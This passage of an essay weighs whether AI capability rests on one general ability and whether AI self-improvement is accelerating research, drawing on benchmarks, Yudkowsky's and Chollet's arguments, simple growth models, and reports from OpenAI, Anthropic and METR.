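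The same article describes a weakness that better reasoning has not overcome. Nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot, and all of them got full marks for steering it through a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. The robot kept failing to grasp things. Every model that put a box on a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms.

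### Benchmark scores and real work

Two models that score about the same on a broad index can perform differently at an ordinary job, which would be unexpected if one general ability lay behind all of a model's scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI's overall benchmark index put GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly level. But in Hong's test on Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65 per cent when measured against the standard for employees, 17 points below Fable. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

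In the research tasks Hong describes, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the findings that mattered, and preferred their own output to better work by people. None of these faults is obviously a failure of memory or speed. The models' preference for their own output would make the other faults hard to fix by running a model for longer, since extra attempts help only if the model can recognise the best one.

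The two models rank in the opposite order on other tests of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments on which Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. Still, two models that tie on an index can each be better at different things. The newsletter writer thezvi finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted, a weakness that a benchmark with precise questions doesn't test.

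Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for more trials on tasks people have actually done, even if a person has to judge the results subjectively, because the usual benchmarks all run into similar bottlenecks. The Remote Labor Index does this on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total and came from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

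The best system scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. This is rapid progress on work that somebody paid for, but the trend doesn't isolate the effect of any single change. The models changed in many ways between releases, and for Fable 5 the evaluators had also strengthened the software around the model.

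A jump of this size does not require a dramatic repair either, because the index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. Suppose a typical project has 20 requirements, a client rejects it if any one fails, and failures are independent. A system that meets each requirement 83 per cent of the time will complete about 2 per cent of its projects, while one that meets each requirement 96 per cent of the time will complete about 44 per cent. Nearly the whole rise could therefore come from many modest improvements, or from one that made every step more reliable, such as checking finished work.

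Ethan Mollick's tests of the same model, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), suggest the improvement is broad. Given one request, Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, though Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI and finds its remaining gaps harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

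### A sense for computer code

Writing software is a good test of whether a single added faculty can make up for weak general intelligence, because Yudkowsky made a definite prediction about it in 2002. People see a face at once but have to reason through a program line by line, and he blamed the fragility of software partly on this. He suggested that a mind with a sense for code might perceive a program's structure as directly as people perceive a face, and could then exceed human programmers "with relatively primitive general intelligence".

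He expected engineers to build such a sense by hand. Senses evolved early and depend less than other faculties on the rest of the mind, so he thought they were among the few parts of intelligence that a specialised project could get right. But he doubted that specialised systems would generalise. IBM's Deep Blue played chess using a method that was of no use for anything else.

The closest thing to a test of his prediction is AlphaDev, which Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023. It wrote programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out, adding one instruction at a time as if making moves in a game. One part of its neural network represented the program so far, and another the contents of the processor's memory. It earned rewards for programs that were correct and fast. It found ways to sort very short lists faster than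 the best human versions, by up to 70 per cent for lists of five items, and engineers added them to a widely used programming library. On lists of more than 250,000 items, the improvement was about 1.7 per cent.

As Yudkowsky predicted, AlphaDev outdid expert programmers despite having almost no general intelligence. But the routines it wrote were a few dozen instructions long, and a computer could check whether they met the goal. AlphaDev could not have read a customer's request or decided what a program should do, and most of a programmer's work depends on abilities like these.

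AI systems became good at ordinary programming in a different way. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI further trained GPT language models on public code. The largest, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8 per cent of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Like GPT-3, the new models were text predictors with no special component for code, but they were trained on different text.

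Specialised additions can also become unnecessary as models improve. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave a version of its o1 model extra training in coding and a hand-written strategy for generating, grouping and selecting thousands of candidate programs. Under contest rules, it finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its later model o3 reached a gold-medal score on the same problems without any such strategy, and had learned to write simple test programs to check its own answers. o3 had also had more training, so the comparison does not isolate the strategy's effect.

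The strongest current models continue this pattern. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and lists software engineering as one strength among many. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than a thousand copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and installer. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9 per cent at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6 per cent.

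These models may well have a sense for code, acquired through training rather than designed by an engineer. They take in thousands of lines at once and can often spot a bug without writing out any reasoning. If so, that would support Yudkowsky's view that perceiving code directly is a great advantage, but not his more surprising prediction that such a sense lets a mind of modest general intelligence overtake human programmers. The systems that now rival professionals across most of programming also do expert-level mathematics and science. That prediction remains untested for programming as a whole, because nobody has given a weak general model an excellent sense for code and nothing else.

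A 2024 study gives better evidence on whether skill at code improves other abilities. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere pretrained small language models, of up to 2.8 billion weights, with and without code in the training data. Compared with training on text alone, their best recipe improved scores on natural-language reasoning by 8.2 per cent and on general knowledge by 4.2 per cent, and raised scores on code twelvefold.

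## Whether an improvement in one ability can drive improvement in the rest

Skill at writing code might improve an AI system's other abilities indirectly. People build AI systems by writing code, so a model that programs well can help its developers build a successor that may be better at everything. Similarly, a student who learns faster will end up better at chemistry, French and chess, whereas better hearing mostly just helps a student hear. If lifting a limit improves an ability that helps improve others, the eventual gain could be much larger than the immediate one.

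### Improvements that trigger further improvements

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. His example of the weak kind is human culture, in which knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, the mind that produces the improvements also gets better. For instance, a program that became good at programming could rewrite its own memory system, reason better as a result, and then find improvements to its memory that it had missed.

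He expected the early rounds to add little, because a system that understands only a few of its own parts can improve only those, and its human programmers still do nearly all the work. He therefore warned designers not to count on self-improvement to turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one. He also described a stage at which AI does a significant share of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At the next stage, AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well.

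Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to the release of $k$ more on average. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system triggers $k$ further improvements of the same size. If $k$ is below 1, the total effect of one improvement is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

A 10-point improvement grows to about 11 points if $k$ is 0.1, 20 if $k$ is 0.5 and 100 if $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

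The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes, because a few of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that could edit itself while running might finish a round quickly. Today's developers use one model to help design the next, but training the new model can take months.

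The philosopher David Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems a mind can design. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. A model might get much better at medicine and translation but hardly any better at designing AI, in which case $k$ would be small even if the model's test scores were high.

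### A simple model of growth

When many improvements are under way at once, it is easier to treat ability as growing continuously. The simplest model is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^r.$$

Here $I$ is ability, $t$ is time, $c$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ measures how strongly ability speeds its own growth. If $r$ is 0, ability rises by the same amount every year, whatever its level. Dividing both sides by $I$ gives the growth rate relative to current ability, which is $c\,I^{r-1}$.

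If $r$ is below 1, this relative rate falls as ability rises. If $r$ is exactly 1, it stays constant, and growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, it keeps rising, and starting from ability $I_0$ the model reaches infinity after a time of

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,c\,I_0^{\,r-1}}.$$

The table shows how long each doubling takes when ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year:

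| $r$ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

In the last row, all the doublings together take only 10 years. No real ability becomes infinite, so the model must break down before then.

The model leaves out experiments, hardware and data, none of which automatically keeps up when researchers get cleverer. A simple extension adds computing power, $K$:

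$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^r K^s.$$

If a company doubles its computing power every year and $s$ is positive, progress accelerates even when $r$ is 0 and there is no feedback. Accelerating progress is therefore not enough to show that AI is improving itself.

The model also assumes that $r$ stays the same, although good ideas may become harder to find. In the most pessimistic case that Yudkowsky describes, the gain from $w$ units of work is only $\ln w$. Doing 1,000 units of work then brings a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units raises the next gain only to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.

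Ability also has no natural unit. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. This steady rise implies an $r$ of 0 if each point represents an equal gain in ability, but an $r$ of 1 if every 14 points represents a doubling, because ability would then be growing exponentially.

### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

François Chollet argued against runaway growth in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it point by point the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

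Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain suits a human body and might not survive in an octopus's body, and children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that improving a brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

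Yudkowsky replies that the theorem's average includes countless worlds without any patterns, and ours is not one of them. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the learning rule predicts about a 67 per cent chance of heads. A rule that always predicts 73 per cent is better for a coin with exactly that bias, but the learning rule soon does almost as well and also works for other coins. He argues that human intelligence is similarly more general than an octopus's, and that this is why people have been able to walk on the Moon.

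He accepts that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but sees no reason it must need much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed all human knowledge of the game. Go suits his argument because a computer can simulate it perfectly at high speed, which it can't do with a clinical trial. Language models have since given both sides some support. They learned much of what they can do from human writing, so culture was as important as Chollet thought, but they absorbed it far faster than any child.

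Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains share nearly the same design, so differences between people reveal little about what other designs could do. For example, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't build one. This answers the objection well, but it is not evidence that a better design would gain such power.

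Chollet also argues that AI is the work of billions of people and their accumulated tools rather than of individuals, so a single AI could not outdo them. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the group's loss on the slowness of human speech, a limit that AI systems might not share. But building an AI system, unlike playing a chess game, involves more than any one person understands.

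The main disagreement is about bottlenecks. Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts limit how much the whole system improves, and that this is why science has progressed at a roughly linear pace. He denies that human brains were ever a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

Yudkowsky tests that denial by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't run physical experiments any faster. He guesses that AI might then progress 50 times faster instead of a thousand. By Amdahl's law, even a fiftyfold gain requires about 98 per cent of the work to speed up, which is a demanding assumption, although faster researchers could also choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

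Yudkowsky adds that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of stalling for lack of one resource, such as wheat. That growth is strong evidence against Chollet's claim that feedback can't produce exponential growth in practice. But it corresponds to an $r$ of about 1, with doublings that take decades, so it does not support a runaway. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly. He blames human bureaucracy and would not expect a single mind to have that problem, but this is a conjecture.

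In a later post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Eventually the ball is so close to a perfect sphere that further work makes hardly any difference. There may well be such a bound, but we can't infer from its existence how close human intelligence is to it.

### What AI agents contribute to AI research

Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about systems that did not yet exist. AI companies now use agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

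Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as OpenAI acknowledged. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the report as covered by the technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
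| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Suppose a new idea requires one task of each of the five kinds, and success at one doesn't affect the others. Agents would then complete all five without help only about 1.4 per cent of the time. In practice, people step in where agents fail, so human work concentrates on those tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, predicted that the least automatable tasks would take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Chollet described this mechanism, which limits the speed-up but does not prevent it.

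People still supply most of the ideas in AI research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher's idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This resembles the stage Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which AI does much of the work and people supply the creativity, but there are early signs of the next stage.

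Agents have also made little progress when left to improve a training method by themselves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The test used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour, so $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. More capable models have appeared since.

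Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust those forecasts, but the agents did improve.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

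More work by agents does not necessarily mean faster progress. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of about 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, up from 0.5 in May. But on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, capabilities have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and much of the agents' work came too late to affect finished models.

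The strongest evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the company's research. Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

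METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. In informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. If half the work went 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

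There are reasons to doubt the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace, could also explain the progress of Anthropic's public models, so the evidence for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models.

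Pretraining shows the sharpest change. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's models on a sample of its own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

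Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with automation playing a smaller part, although AI contributed to the design of the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that two years of ordinary human research took effect all at once, on computing power that earlier models had not used. The timing supports this, because the change came in February, but until June OpenAI's research agents together worked fewer hours than its human researchers. Agents are therefore unlikely to have caused the initial drop, though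 they may have helped to sustain it.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore need not mean that ability accelerated as much. thezvi also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of OpenAI changing how its models divide text into tokens.

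### How to distinguish feedback from spending

AI companies have been increasing their computing power and their use of agents at the same time, so an overall acceleration isn't enough to tell which is responsible. To separate the two, a company could randomly assign its research teams either its newest agents or last year's, give every team the same computing power, and compare the improvements they find.

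In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as much as a full team without agents, the agents raise output per person by two thirds. This is only rough evidence, because the researchers didn't have to make the trade.

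Companies could also report how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of performance. Better methods lower this amount, but buying more computers doesn't. If AI feedback is strong, the amount should fall faster with each generation of agents, even when the number of human researchers and their budget for experiments stay the same.

The next few years of loss data will also be informative. If the drop in 2026 came from a backlog of research and unused computing power, progress should slow once OpenAI has used them up. If feedback is driving it, the fast pace should continue or increase without faster growth in spending. But a slowdown would not settle the question, because some text is impossible to predict and OpenAI doesn't know how close its models are to the lowest possible loss.

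Feedback that improves general ability should also speed up progress on tasks developers did not target. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived, when developers were also using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on the WeirdML V2 test. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. If progress speeds up only on the kinds of task developers train for, investment in that training is a more likely cause than a general ability improving itself.
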